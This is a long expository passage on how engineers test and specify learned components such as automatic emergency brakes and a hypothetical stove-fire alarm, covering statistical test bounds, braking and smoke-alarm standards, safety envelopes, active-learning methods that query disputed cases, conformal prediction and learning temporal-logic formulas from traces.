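If a system fails with probability p in each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To lower the bound to one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure.

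Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. The result would apply only to the software that drove those miles, because an update can change a car's behaviour, as a Waymo update did around school buses.

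Deriving a component's requirement from the system's can greatly reduce testing. In the earlier example, the automatic brake could fail to act in at most one emergency per 100 million km. Testing this on the road would take 300 million km without such a failure. Testing the derived requirement, a failure rate of at most 1 per cent of emergencies, would take 300 staged emergencies without a failure. The result would then depend on the assumed number of emergencies per kilometre and on the staged emergencies being like real ones.

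The trials also have to be independent, but SMIRK's 208,884 pictures were not, because they came from simulated video at ten pictures a second. Within 80 metres, the complete component missed about 2 per cent of pedestrians. If misses were independent, only 0.4 per cent of five-picture sequences would contain two or more, but 2.3 per cent did. Misses therefore tend to come in runs, and a run is more likely than a single miss to delay braking.

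What counts as a trial depends on what testers want to estimate. To estimate the share of kinds of pedestrian that the component can't recognise, they have to count each person in the verification data as one trial, and there were only three people. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few trials. Even if the component had recognised all three people in every picture, the exact formula would give an upper bound of 63 per cent, so the component might still fail for more than half of all kinds of pedestrian.

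### A braking rule made partly of examples

Regulators can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so they prescribe tests. In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. Congress had asked for systems that warn the driver when a collision is imminent and brake if the driver doesn't (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

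The standard has a general requirement and a set of tests. According to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*, the brakes must come on when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent, at any speed above 6.2 mph (10 km/h) and up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. The tests are stricter and require the car to avoid any contact with the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h).

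On the test track, a soft dummy shaped like a car stands still, drives slowly or brakes in front of the test car. Adult-sized mannequins walk or run into the test car's path, or stand in or walk along its lane, and a child-sized one runs out from behind parked cars. The test car has to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

Each of these scenes is a positive example, but it is more useful than a recording because testers can pick any speed within the ranges the standard gives, so one scene covers infinitely many cases. The standard also has two negative examples, both with the car travelling at 80 km/h. In one, it drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. In both cases, the automatic system may add no more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity to any braking by the driver.

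The tests partly define "imminent". When the driver doesn't brake, the car must avoid a stationary dummy car from speeds of up to 80 km/h. At 80 km/h, a car that decelerates at 6.43 m/s² must start braking 38 metres away. A driver could still steer around the dummy at that distance, so a system that waits until a collision is unavoidable fails the test. Above 62 mph (100 km/h) there is no such test, and manufacturers have only the word "imminent" to guide them.

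Two negative examples can't rule out many kinds of false alarm. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports complaints from truck drivers that automatic brakes reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks braked with nothing in the way, in some cases coming to a complete stop in their lane. The new standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, but neither of its two false-alarm tests for cars includes a shadow or a bend.

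Manufacturers could also tune a detector to the dummies, since they know what the dummies look like. The UN regulation for cars that keep their own lane on motorways leaves more to the examiner. As Hoss and colleagues describe it, the regulation requires tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of the sensors' field of view, and an independent technical service chooses and varies the details.

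It is uncertain whether and when the American standard will apply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' association, challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. It cited preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, which had trouble at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The extension is still a proposal, although some headlines described it as final. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may deviate and add checks that the system detects its own malfunctions, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate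 Extended by Two Years*.

Safety campaigners call the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which finds it odd that the same department is hurrying to approve driverless cars that rely on automatic braking. The dispute is about a measurable standard. NHTSA doubts that manufacturers can build cars that pass in time, and anyone can check that doubt on a test track.

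### Burning foam and hamburgers

Makers of smoke alarms have worked with prescribed examples for much longer. EN 14604, the European standard for household alarms, uses four test fires: smouldering wood, glowing cotton, burning plastic foam and burning heptane, a liquid fuel. Recent editions of UL 217, the American standard, test alarms with both fires and a harmless source of smoke, hamburgers under a grill.

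UL 217 attaches a measurement to each example. Instruments in the test room record the percentage of light that the smoke blocks per foot of air. The alarm must sound before this reaches 5 per cent with burning polyurethane foam, and before it reaches 12 per cent with smouldering foam. With the hamburgers, the alarm must stay silent at least until it reaches 1.5 per cent.

An alarm that measured blocked light exactly could pass these three tests with a single threshold of 3 per cent. Ordinary alarms measure it only indirectly, for example by the light that smoke particles scatter onto a sensor. Particles from flames, smouldering foam and meat differ in size and colour, so smoke that blocks the same amount of light can give different readings. The standard sets its limit on a quantity that the alarm doesn't measure directly, as with the thermal camera and the polished pan. But laboratories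 can measure that quantity, so two of them can agree on whether an alarm has passed.

The makers of the stove alarm could copy this arrangement. They could heat measured amounts of oil in listed pans until it ignites, and require the alarm to sound at least 30 seconds earlier, if that is how long a person needs to reach the stove. They could also require the alarm to stay silent while a steak is seared and a kettle is boiled. Nobody would have to label individual pictures of the heating oil, because the time between each picture and ignition would show whether the alarm should already have sounded. The makers would still have to choose the foods and pans, just as hamburgers and not toast were chosen for UL 217.

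### A written limit around a learned driver

Engineers can also let the learned component choose actions and add a written rule, called a safety envelope, that overrides dangerous choices. The best-known safety envelope for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

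The distance formula of Seshia and colleagues has a weakness that RSS avoids. Another driver can cut in and break the minimum distance, though the automated car has done nothing wrong. RSS instead defines what each driver owes the others. For a car that follows another, the rule assumes that the car in front may suddenly brake as hard as possible. The car behind may go on accelerating during its response time and must then brake at least at a set rate. Write v for the speed of the car behind, u for that of the car in front, r for the response time, a for the greatest acceleration during it, b for the braking that the car behind guarantees and B for the hardest braking of the car in front. The gap must be at least

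vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 6.43 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then about 30 metres. If the learned driver lets the gap shrink below that, the envelope makes the car brake.

Similar rules cover cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked. If every car follows the rules and the assumptions about braking hold, provably no collisions occur. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned driver chooses its actions, so developers can retrain the driver without repeating the proof.

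In a car, the numbers in the formula come from perception. If the camera measures the gap as 32 metres when it is 28, the envelope permits a gap that is two metres too short. If the detector misses the car in front, the formula has no gap to check and the envelope never intervenes. If it detects a car that doesn't exist, the envelope brakes unnecessarily.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use the envelope to decide which perception errors matter. A safety-critical miss makes a dangerous situation look safe by the rules, and a safety-critical ghost makes a safe situation look dangerous. Mistaking a van for a lorry 200 metres ahead is usually neither. Counting these errors gives developers a better measure than overall accuracy, one derived from the system's requirement. To count the misses, they still need to know what was on the road.

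The same authors propose separate perception systems, for example one with cameras and one with radar and laser sensors, to reduce the amount of testing. If each system misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, testers could establish the individual rates with 30,000 trials per system, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take 300 million. Independence is a strong assumption, because heavy rain can affect both systems and networks often make the same mistakes, as the copies of BiT did on ObjectNet. If only one in a hundred of each system's misses is shared, the combined system fails once in a million, a hundred times as often as calculated.

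### When only the whole car can be judged

Seshia and colleagues treat end-to-end networks, which go from sensor data to control, separately. When a network only detects objects, the system around it has a specification that gives context for designing the network. An end-to-end network replaces most of that system, leaving little from which to derive requirements.

Developers could still measure an error rate for an end-to-end version of SMIRK, which would have no intermediate outputs. It would have to meet the same main requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and testers could run it through the same 25 scenarios. They could also score it on single pictures, because the simulator has the pedestrian's position and can calculate whether a collision is less than four seconds away.

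Developers who used a single end-to-end network would lose the means to divide a system-level requirement among components. SMIRK's developers could permit one false detection in 1,000 pictures because a radar selects the pictures, and an end-to-end network has no such stage unless someone adds one. Failures would also be harder to trace. SMIRK's extra misses can be traced to one network, and largely to one simulated man in working clothes.

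Performance on recorded pictures is also a weaker guide for a component that drives. If the network brakes a little late, the next picture differs from the one in the recording, and the network must then respond to a situation that its own mistake created. Testers need complete drives to observe this, and each drive counts as one trial. Bounding the failure rate at 1 per cent takes 300 independent drives without a failure for each kind of situation where that bound is wanted.

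A safety envelope helps, but it needs distances and speeds that the end-to-end network doesn't report, so the developers have to install a second perception system to supply them. That system can have requirements like SMIRK's, but it brings back the problem of deciding what counts as a pedestrian, now in the part of the car that is supposed to catch the network's mistakes.

The makers of a stove alarm that goes straight from video to a siren can require 30 seconds' warning before a fire and test this with a clock. But burning sugar under a glass lid may fill the pan with smoke and then go out by itself. Since no fire follows, the requirement doesn't determine whether the alarm should have sounded, and the makers have to ask the people who would be in the kitchen.

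## Deciding the cases that the examples leave open

The makers of the stove alarm can ask people about burning sugar under a glass lid only if somebody has thought of that case. Some methods search automatically for cases the examples leave open. Most of them compare several rules that fit all the examples and look for inputs on which the rules give different answers.

### Asking about an input on which two rules differ

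Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, build short programs without loops from a stock of components, such as additions and comparisons. The user supplies a few inputs with their correct outputs, and the method then repeats these steps:

1. Find a program that fits every example so far.
2. Look for a second program that also fits every example, and for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Course slides from Purdue University call this a distinguishing input.
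3. If the search finds one, ask the user for the correct output, add it to the examples and start again.
4. If no such input exists, stop, because all the programs that fit now behave identically.

A solver carries out the search. This software either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or proves that none exist, in which case the search can stop.

Suppose the stove alarm gets three yes-or-no readings: whether the pan is hot, whether there is smoke, and whether the room is empty. A rule may use one reading or join two with "and" or "or", so there are nine possible rules. The makers have labelled one case where the alarm should react, when all three readings are "yes", and one where it should stay silent, when all three are "no", and all nine rules fit both cases.

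| Two rules that fit | Case on which they differ | The makers' answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot" and "smoke" | Hot pan, no smoke, somebody there | Stay silent | 6 |
| "Smoke" and "hot and empty" | Hot pan, no smoke, nobody there | React | 3 |
| "Empty" and "hot and empty" | Cool pan, no smoke, nobody there | Stay silent | 1 |

Three questions leave only "hot and empty", which also determines the answers for the three cases that nobody has labelled. But suppose people want the alarm to react to a hot pan if there is smoke or the room is empty. That rule also fits all five labels, but it was never among the nine because it uses three readings. The loop stops with an alarm that ignores a hot, smoking pan while somebody is asleep at the table, and the makers never get a question about that case. The proof in the last step covers only programs that the components can form, so the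 makers still have to check the finished rule.

The number of questions needed depends on the class of rules and on which inputs the method picks. Eighty temperature thresholds fitted a "no" at 20 degrees and a "yes" at 100, and asking about the middle remaining reading each time narrows them to one after at most seven questions. For the sixteen-pixel camera with 10,000 labelled pictures and no restriction on the rules, people would have to label all the other 55,536 pictures.

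Someone or something also has to supply the answers. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that this source, the oracle, is usually a general-purpose solver and sometimes a human user. If a formal specification exists, as for a program that returns the largest number in a list, software can find a candidate's mistakes without asking anyone (lecture slides by Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye, 2021). Jha and colleagues also applied their method to programs that had been deliberately made hard to read, which can be run to get the correct output for any input. *CodeARC* (2025) similarly has language models query a hidden function and try to reconstruct it. The stove alarm has no hidden function to query, so people have to answer.

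People can answer questions about hot pans and empty rooms, but a solver that works with camera pixels might produce a picture that looks like random noise, and nobody could say whether it shows danger. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes this as a known problem with programs that choose their own questions. One remedy is to draw the questions from a realistic model of the inputs. The makers could choose only from real kitchen recordings, but then they would get no questions about scenes that nobody has filmed.

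### "I don't know" as a permitted answer

A component can also meet an open case after its release. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a form of learning for this situation, known as KWIK. For each input, the program either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know", after which it receives the correct answer. It has to meet two conditions:

- Every answer it gives must be within a distance ε of the correct one. A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run may be at most δ.
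- The number of times it outputs "I don't know" must stay within a fixed bound.

For a finite class H and labels without errors, a simple algorithm keeps the version space (the functions in H that fit every example so far) and answers only if all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and the correct answer then eliminates at least one function. It can therefore output "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

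Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. Twenty regulars can form 1,048,576 groups, but there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so the program outputs "I don't know" on at most 379 evenings.

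Unlike a PAC guarantee, this one holds even if later inputs come from a different source than the examples, or if an opponent chooses them. Suppose the homes in the temperature example gave a "no" at 39 degrees and a "yes" at 91. The alarm with a threshold of 90 would miss every pan in the canteen, whereas a KWIK learner would output "I don't know" for the first one. If that pan is at 70 degrees and somebody labels it dangerous, only thresholds from 40 to 70 still fit the examples.

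A learner that guesses may also never get the evidence that would correct it. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a program looks for the lowest-cost route of three and learns the cost of a road only by taking it. After one trip along the second route, it fits a formula to the costs so far and estimates the three routes at 14, 13 and 14. It then takes the second route every time, although the first costs 12. A KWIK learner calculates which costs follow from its data. It finds that the cost of one road on the first route is still unknown, so it tries that route.

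Avoiding every mistake can take a very large number of questions. One example is learning a rule under which the component reacts only if certain yes-or-no features are all present. With n features, a learner that answers "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, all of them missed dangers. A KWIK learner, which must avoid every mistake, may have to answer "I don't know" a number of times that grows in proportion to 2^(n/2). For 30 features, n + 1 is 31 and 2^(n/2) is 32,768.

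The guarantee of correct answers also assumes that the right function is in the class. Li and colleagues leave open how to adapt their framework when it isn't.

### Noticing what the training pictures lack

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call the general problem inductive ambiguity identification. A program should detect when its training data leave a classification open, and ask people only then.

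Taylor and colleagues illustrate this problem with an old story about the US Army, which they call a parable and which may not be true. A network learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones remarkably well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The network had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues of a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier for insects on microscope slides had relied on the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were made.

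A program that solved the problem would detect that its pictures include no Soviet tank under cloud and no American tank in sunshine, and would request a label for one. If it represents "how much light matters" as an unknown quantity, it can calculate that a sunny picture of an American tank is ambiguous. The difficulty is choosing the right quantities to represent. A stove alarm that represents smoke and steam but not lids can't detect that its examples leave open whether a lid matters. If it represents too many quantities, it might request labels about the colour of pans for weeks before requesting any about lids.

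Taylor and colleagues wanted stronger guarantees than existing methods gave, because they were considering systems for which even one serious mistake could be unacceptable. Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes of functions, such as small finite ones. In a variant that allowed the right function to be outside the class, the number of labels needed could grow exponentially with the number of input quantities. Most other methods assumed that inputs in use would resemble those available during training. That assumption fails if, for example, an army learns about the detector and disguises its tanks.

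### Training classifiers to disagree

A neural network can produce too many functions to list, and retraining it with new random seeds often produces the same unwanted rule. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead train several classifiers to differ from one another, a method they call DivDis.

In their running example, every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could therefore go by the animal or by the background. DivDis trains one network with several output stages, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. It also uses a second set of pictures, from the setting where people will use the classifier, which nobody has labelled. Training looks for settings that make this total small:

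Σ C(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ)

C(fᵢ) measures the errors of head i on the labelled pictures. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between heads i and j on the unlabelled pictures, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. R(fᵢ) penalises a head whose mix of answers differs from the one the developers expect, such as a head that answers "cow" every time. λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the parts.

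Suppose two heads each answer "cow" for half of the unlabelled pictures. If they always agree or always disagree, one answer reveals the other, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It is zero if knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other, in which case the heads agree on half of the pictures. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same features.

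The developers then label the few unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets most of them right. A single labelled picture, such as one of a cow in a desert, can be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-CC, an image dataset. In its training images, every land bird appears against land and every water bird against water. The test images also include the other two combinations, and the score is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations.

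| Method, with two heads or networks | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, with extra labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Extra labels helped little when the two networks had learned much the same rule. DivDis normally used 16 extra labels, but with only four it outperformed two methods that used 128 labels to adjust a network.

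The method also worked on a larger set of tissue images, where the task was to detect tumours in samples from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled images. DivDis got 90.4 per cent right, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of the other methods. It did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 per cent. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1 per cent there when its developers tuned it with labels that identified the groups. Tuning on average accuracy instead lowered JTT to 40.6 per cent but left DivDis at 55.0.

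The unlabelled data must include the open case. For the chest X-rays in which age and illness coincided, the developers would have needed X-rays of adults without Covid-19, but not their diagnoses. The makers of the stove alarm could make recordings in a few hundred kitchens, but if nobody there burned sugar under a lid, there would be no recording of that case for which the heads could give different outputs.

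### How often the candidates should differ

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues work on the same problem, which they call concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the ability to extend a concept safely from one context to a more general one. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable version, in which a classifier has to reproduce the intended concept on new pictures using only labelled pictures from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new. If two concepts coincide on all the labelled pictures, those pictures can't show which concept is intended. The paper's method, ACE, therefore first trains a classifier for each candidate concept, as DivDis does.

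DivDis and an earlier method, D-BAT, differ in how much disagreement they encourage. DivDis works best when the true candidates are statistically independent, which usually means that they differ on about 50 per cent of new pictures, a share that Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate. D-BAT encourages disagreement on every picture. But smoke and very hot pans usually occur together, so a smoke detector and a heat detector might differ on only a few per cent of kitchen recordings. Training two heads to differ more often than that would produce heads that match neither concept.

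With ACE, developers set only a minimum. Suppose they have 1,000 unlabelled recordings and set the minimum at 10 per cent. The method finds the 50 recordings for which "react" from the first head and "stay silent" from the second is most likely, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the 50 on which the opposite combination is most likely. It doesn't push the heads apart on the other 900. As the heads change, it selects the recordings again. (In practice it does this in small batches.)

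Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets while varying the mix rate from 10 to 100 per cent. With its minimum set to 10 per cent, ACE did best at a mix rate of 10 per cent, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With its minimum set to 50 per cent, it did best at rates of 50 per cent and above, and poorly below that. DivDis did best at 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100.

Developers therefore need a rough idea of how often unknown rules differ on unlabelled pictures. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimums and keeping the highest that the heads can satisfy without a marked rise in error. This gave a strong signal on artificial data and a moderate one on realistic pictures. They concede that their cut-off for a marked rise was somewhat ad hoc, and they chose it using the true mix rates and test results.

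They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds dataset, in which a few training pictures break the usual pairing of bird and background. The figures in brackets are the reported spread in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% (10.2) |
| DivDis | 67.7% (8.1) |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 70.9% (2.3) |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 53.9% (12.8) |

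The gap between the best version of ACE and DivDis is smaller than the spread of DivDis's results. Lee and colleagues reported at least 81 per cent for DivDis on these pictures with their own set-up, so its score depends heavily on details of training. In the comparison across mix rates, Daniels and colleagues also used the test labels to decide which head represented which concept. Developers with a new product would have to match heads to concepts using the few labels they collect.

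A later part of the work concerns sensors that someone may have tampered with. The network learns from cases in which the measurements are reliable, and must then separate good outcomes from ones that only appear good in the measurements. ACE beat DivDis on both tasks, but an existing method that checks for signs of tampering scored highest on both.

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone may not produce the intended concept. Two heads can both detect smoke and differ only over an irrelevant feature, such as reflections in a window. Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, partly funded the research, and a patent application covers the method, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

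### Staying close to the examples

A component can also exclude open cases from the concept. Taylor and colleagues call a concept conservative if it excludes highly atypical examples and edge cases. They imagine a machine that has to make screwdrivers after training on 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. The simplest rule that fits might also cover a tiny screwdriver that is cheap to make but useless. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 originals, which the machine can't copy exactly. The researchers want a rule between these two, but admit that it isn't clear what a reasonable conservative concept would be. One of their suggestions is to accept only unambiguously positive cases.

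A conservative rule accepts an input only if every function in the version space, meaning every function consistent with the examples, accepts it. For example, if 20 degrees is labelled "not dangerous" and 100 degrees is labelled "dangerous", the conservative concept of dangerous heat starts at 100 degrees, because the remaining thresholds disagree about readings from 21 to 99.

That boundary would be sensible for a machine that needs permission to act. If a robot may pick up only pans that clearly resemble ones people have labelled safe to touch, it leaves some cool pans on the stove, which does little harm. But an alarm with the same kind of boundary would stay silent about every kind of danger that the examples don't show. SMIRK's anomaly detector drew such a boundary around familiar pedestrians, and it made the system miss a construction worker in thousands of pictures.

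The makers can train the alarm to recognize harmless heat instead of dangerous heat, with a tight boundary around the harmless examples. The alarm then stays silent only for scenes that clearly resemble those examples.

| Concept with the tight boundary | Alarm's response from 21 to 99 degrees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous heat | Silence | It misses a danger |
| Harmless heat | Sound | It sounds for ordinary cooking |

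Each choice determines only which mistake the alarm makes in open cases, not where danger begins. If the alarm sounded at 21 degrees, people would soon remove the battery.

In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a powerful AI system with the goal of producing smiles. With a loose concept of a smile, the system might make microscopic smiley faces. A conservative concept would restrict it to normal smiles, and conservative planning to normal ways of causing them. Even then, it might give people heroin, an existing drug that makes them smile. Yudkowsky therefore treats conservatism as one safeguard among several. A commenter on Arbital doubts that conservative concepts need separate work, and would leave the matter to the learning algorithm. That may work if the algorithm's objective weights each kind of mistake by its severity, but somebody still has to set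 those weights.

### Guarantees for a classifier that abstains

KWIK learners abstain whenever the functions that fit the examples disagree, so the class of functions must be simple enough to search. Conformal prediction, which Taylor and colleagues also discuss, works with any classifier. It outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

The makers of the stove alarm could use it as follows:

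1. They keep 99 labelled recordings out of training. For each, the network calculates a score that is high if the correct label fits the recording badly.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as a limit.
3. For a new recording, they calculate a score for "dangerous" and another for "harmless", and keep each label whose score is within the limit.
4. If both labels remain, the case is open, and the alarm can abstain.

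Suppose all orders of the 100 recordings, 99 old and one new, are equally likely. This condition is called exchangeability, and under it the score of the new recording's correct label has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within the limit. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one source, but it fails just as easily when the alarm moves from homes to a canteen.

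The percentage can also overstate how reliable the alarm's definite answers are. Suppose the alarm outputs both labels for 500 of 1,000 recordings and a single label for the other 500. A set with both labels is never wrong, so if the sets contain the right label for 950 recordings, all 50 errors are among the single labels. The alarm is then wrong in 10 per cent of the cases in which it gives a definite answer. If fires are rare enough, the errors can include every fire, as with a PAC guarantee. Taylor and colleagues consider such a guarantee insufficient where even a single error could be very harmful.

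### What a brake does while it waits

A classifier can abstain, but a car approaching an obstacle either slows down or doesn't. If the brake does nothing until it gets an answer, abstaining has the same effect as predicting "no collision". A car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in the five seconds a person might take to answer. The Waymo car that queried a remote assistant about a school bus had stopped first, but the assistant still gave the wrong answer.

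The designers have to choose an action for open cases, and the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose they consider failing to prevent a collision 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If p is the probability of a collision, the expected harm is 99p without braking and 1 − p with braking, so braking is better whenever p exceeds 1 per cent. The car would then brake in most open cases, and if it met many of them, it would be unusable or get hit from behind.

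A milder action can gain time to decide an unclear case. Suppose a car at 100 km/h detects something unclear 90 metres ahead and needs two more seconds of pictures to identify it. If the car keeps its speed during those two seconds and then brakes at 6.43 m/s², it needs about 116 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. If it slows at 3 m/s² while it waits and then brakes at the same rate, it stops after about 86 metres. This works only because slowing down is usually safer than continuing, and the heating controller had no such fallback.

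The makers of the stove alarm have more time. Their alarm could send a picture to the cook's phone and sound if nobody replied within ten seconds. It would have to recognise the open case 40 seconds before ignition to leave 30 seconds' warning. It would also have to send pictures rarely, or the cook would stop looking at the phone.

### Errors that all the candidates share

All the methods that compare candidates use disagreement to choose which cases to ask about, so they can miss mistakes that the candidates share. In the example with nine rules, the one remaining rule ignored a hot, smoking pan whenever somebody was in the room. Copies of the image network BiT also shared many of their mistakes on ObjectNet. With only two heads, DivDis can separate the animal from its background, but it would miss a third feature that both heads use.

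Labelling only the disputed cases can't reveal errors that all the candidates share, so developers can also label some pictures chosen at random. Lee and colleagues tried random labelling as a way to choose between heads and found it much less efficient than labelling disputed cases, because the heads agree on most random pictures. That agreement makes random pictures useful for finding shared errors. By the 3/n rule, if the candidates agree on 300 random pictures and are right about all of them, their rate of shared errors is probably below about 1 per cent. A random sample can still miss rare dangers, and it can't include scenes that the collection lacks.

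### When people have no settled answer

Asking people also assumes that they have an answer. AXRP's 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* covers whether a concept has only one correct extrapolation. If sugar is burning under a glass lid, one cook may want the alarm to sound because of the smoke, while another may not because they consider the fire effectively out.

Jha and colleagues' loop would treat the first cook's reply as correct and eliminate every rule that contradicts it. If the second cook had replied first, the makers could have ended up with a different alarm. In either case, they couldn't tell from the alarm that there had been a choice.

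Li and colleagues have an algorithm for uncertain answers. It treats each reply as the toss of a biased coin and estimates the bias. To be within ε of the true share with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs

(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

replies. For an estimate within ten percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, that is 185 replies about one scene. The makers might learn that roughly 60 per cent of cooks want the alarm to sound. They would then know how far people disagree, but they would still have to decide whether it should sound, and labellers would need to know the reason in order to treat the next covered pan in the same way.

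## Written rules in place of examples

Cooks who disagree about burning sugar under a glass lid can give reasons, such as the smoke or the lack of air in the pan. If the makers of the stove alarm turn such a reason into a written rule, people can apply it to pans that nobody has labelled and correct it when they dislike the result. Engineers can write such rules by hand, but several research groups have built programs that derive them from examples, either as formulas about measured quantities or as sentences in ordinary language.

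### The smallest formula that fits

Engineers often know how a system should behave but can't express it in a formal notation. Neider (2022), in *Intelligent Formal Methods*, warns that many users may never acquire the skill needed for such notations. He proposes that users instead supply traces, which are recordings of how a system changes over time, and label each as desired or undesired. A program then looks for a formula that separates the two groups.

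The formulas belong to linear temporal logic, which combines statements that are true or false at each moment. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has four main operators for time:

- X a: a is true at the next moment.
- F a: a is true now or at some later moment.
- G a: a is true now and at every later moment.
- a U b: b is true now or becomes true later, and a is true at every moment before that.

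For example, G(request → F response) means that every request eventually gets a response.

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, define the task as finding the smallest formula that is true for every positive trace and false for every negative one. They measure size by counting the different parts of a formula, including the whole formula itself. Without a preference for small formulas, a program could simply list the differences between the traces it has, which would be of little use for new traces. Their program works as follows:

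1. Start with size 1.
2. Translate the question of whether any formula of this size fits into conditions on yes-or-no variables. Some variables determine which operator or statement stands at each place in the formula. Others record whether each part is true at each moment of each trace.
3. Give the conditions to a solver.
4. If the solver finds suitable values, read the formula off them. Otherwise, increase the size by one and repeat.

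Suppose a thermometer on the pan gives one reading a minute, and h stands for "the pan is at 60°C or above". The makers label four short traces.

| Readings in °C | Is h true? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 65, 70 | no, yes, yes | React |
| 70, 75, 50 | yes, yes, no | React |
| 45, 65, 50 | no, yes, no | Stay silent |
| 65, 50, 70 | yes, no, yes | Stay silent |

The formula F h doesn't fit, because all four traces contain a hot reading. X h, which means that the second reading is hot, wrongly covers the third trace. No other formula of size 3 or less fits either. At size 4, the solver can find

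F(h ∧ X h)

which is true if two consecutive readings are hot at some point. Its four parts are h, X h, h ∧ X h and the whole formula.

Another formula of size 4 also fits all the labels:

X h U (h ∧ X h)

The second formula is true only if the second reading is hot and so is the reading before or after it. The two formulas give different results for the readings 40, 45, 65, 70, where the pan gets hot a minute later. Neider and Gavran's method has no rule for choosing between formulas of the same size, so it could return either. The four labels are therefore not enough to determine the rule, but an engineer who reads the second formula can see that it gives the second minute a special role and reject it for that reason.

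In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) settle such ties by asking the user to label a trace on which two formulas differ, much as Jha and colleagues do for short programs. Their program also prompts the user for reasons. In one example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another. The user rejects the trace "pick up, pick up, deliver", which eliminates a weaker formula that requires only that a delivery occur at some point after each pickup. When prompted to say whether something is missing, the user replies that a delivery should follow a pickup. The program needs 16 labelled traces with this hint and 20 without it.

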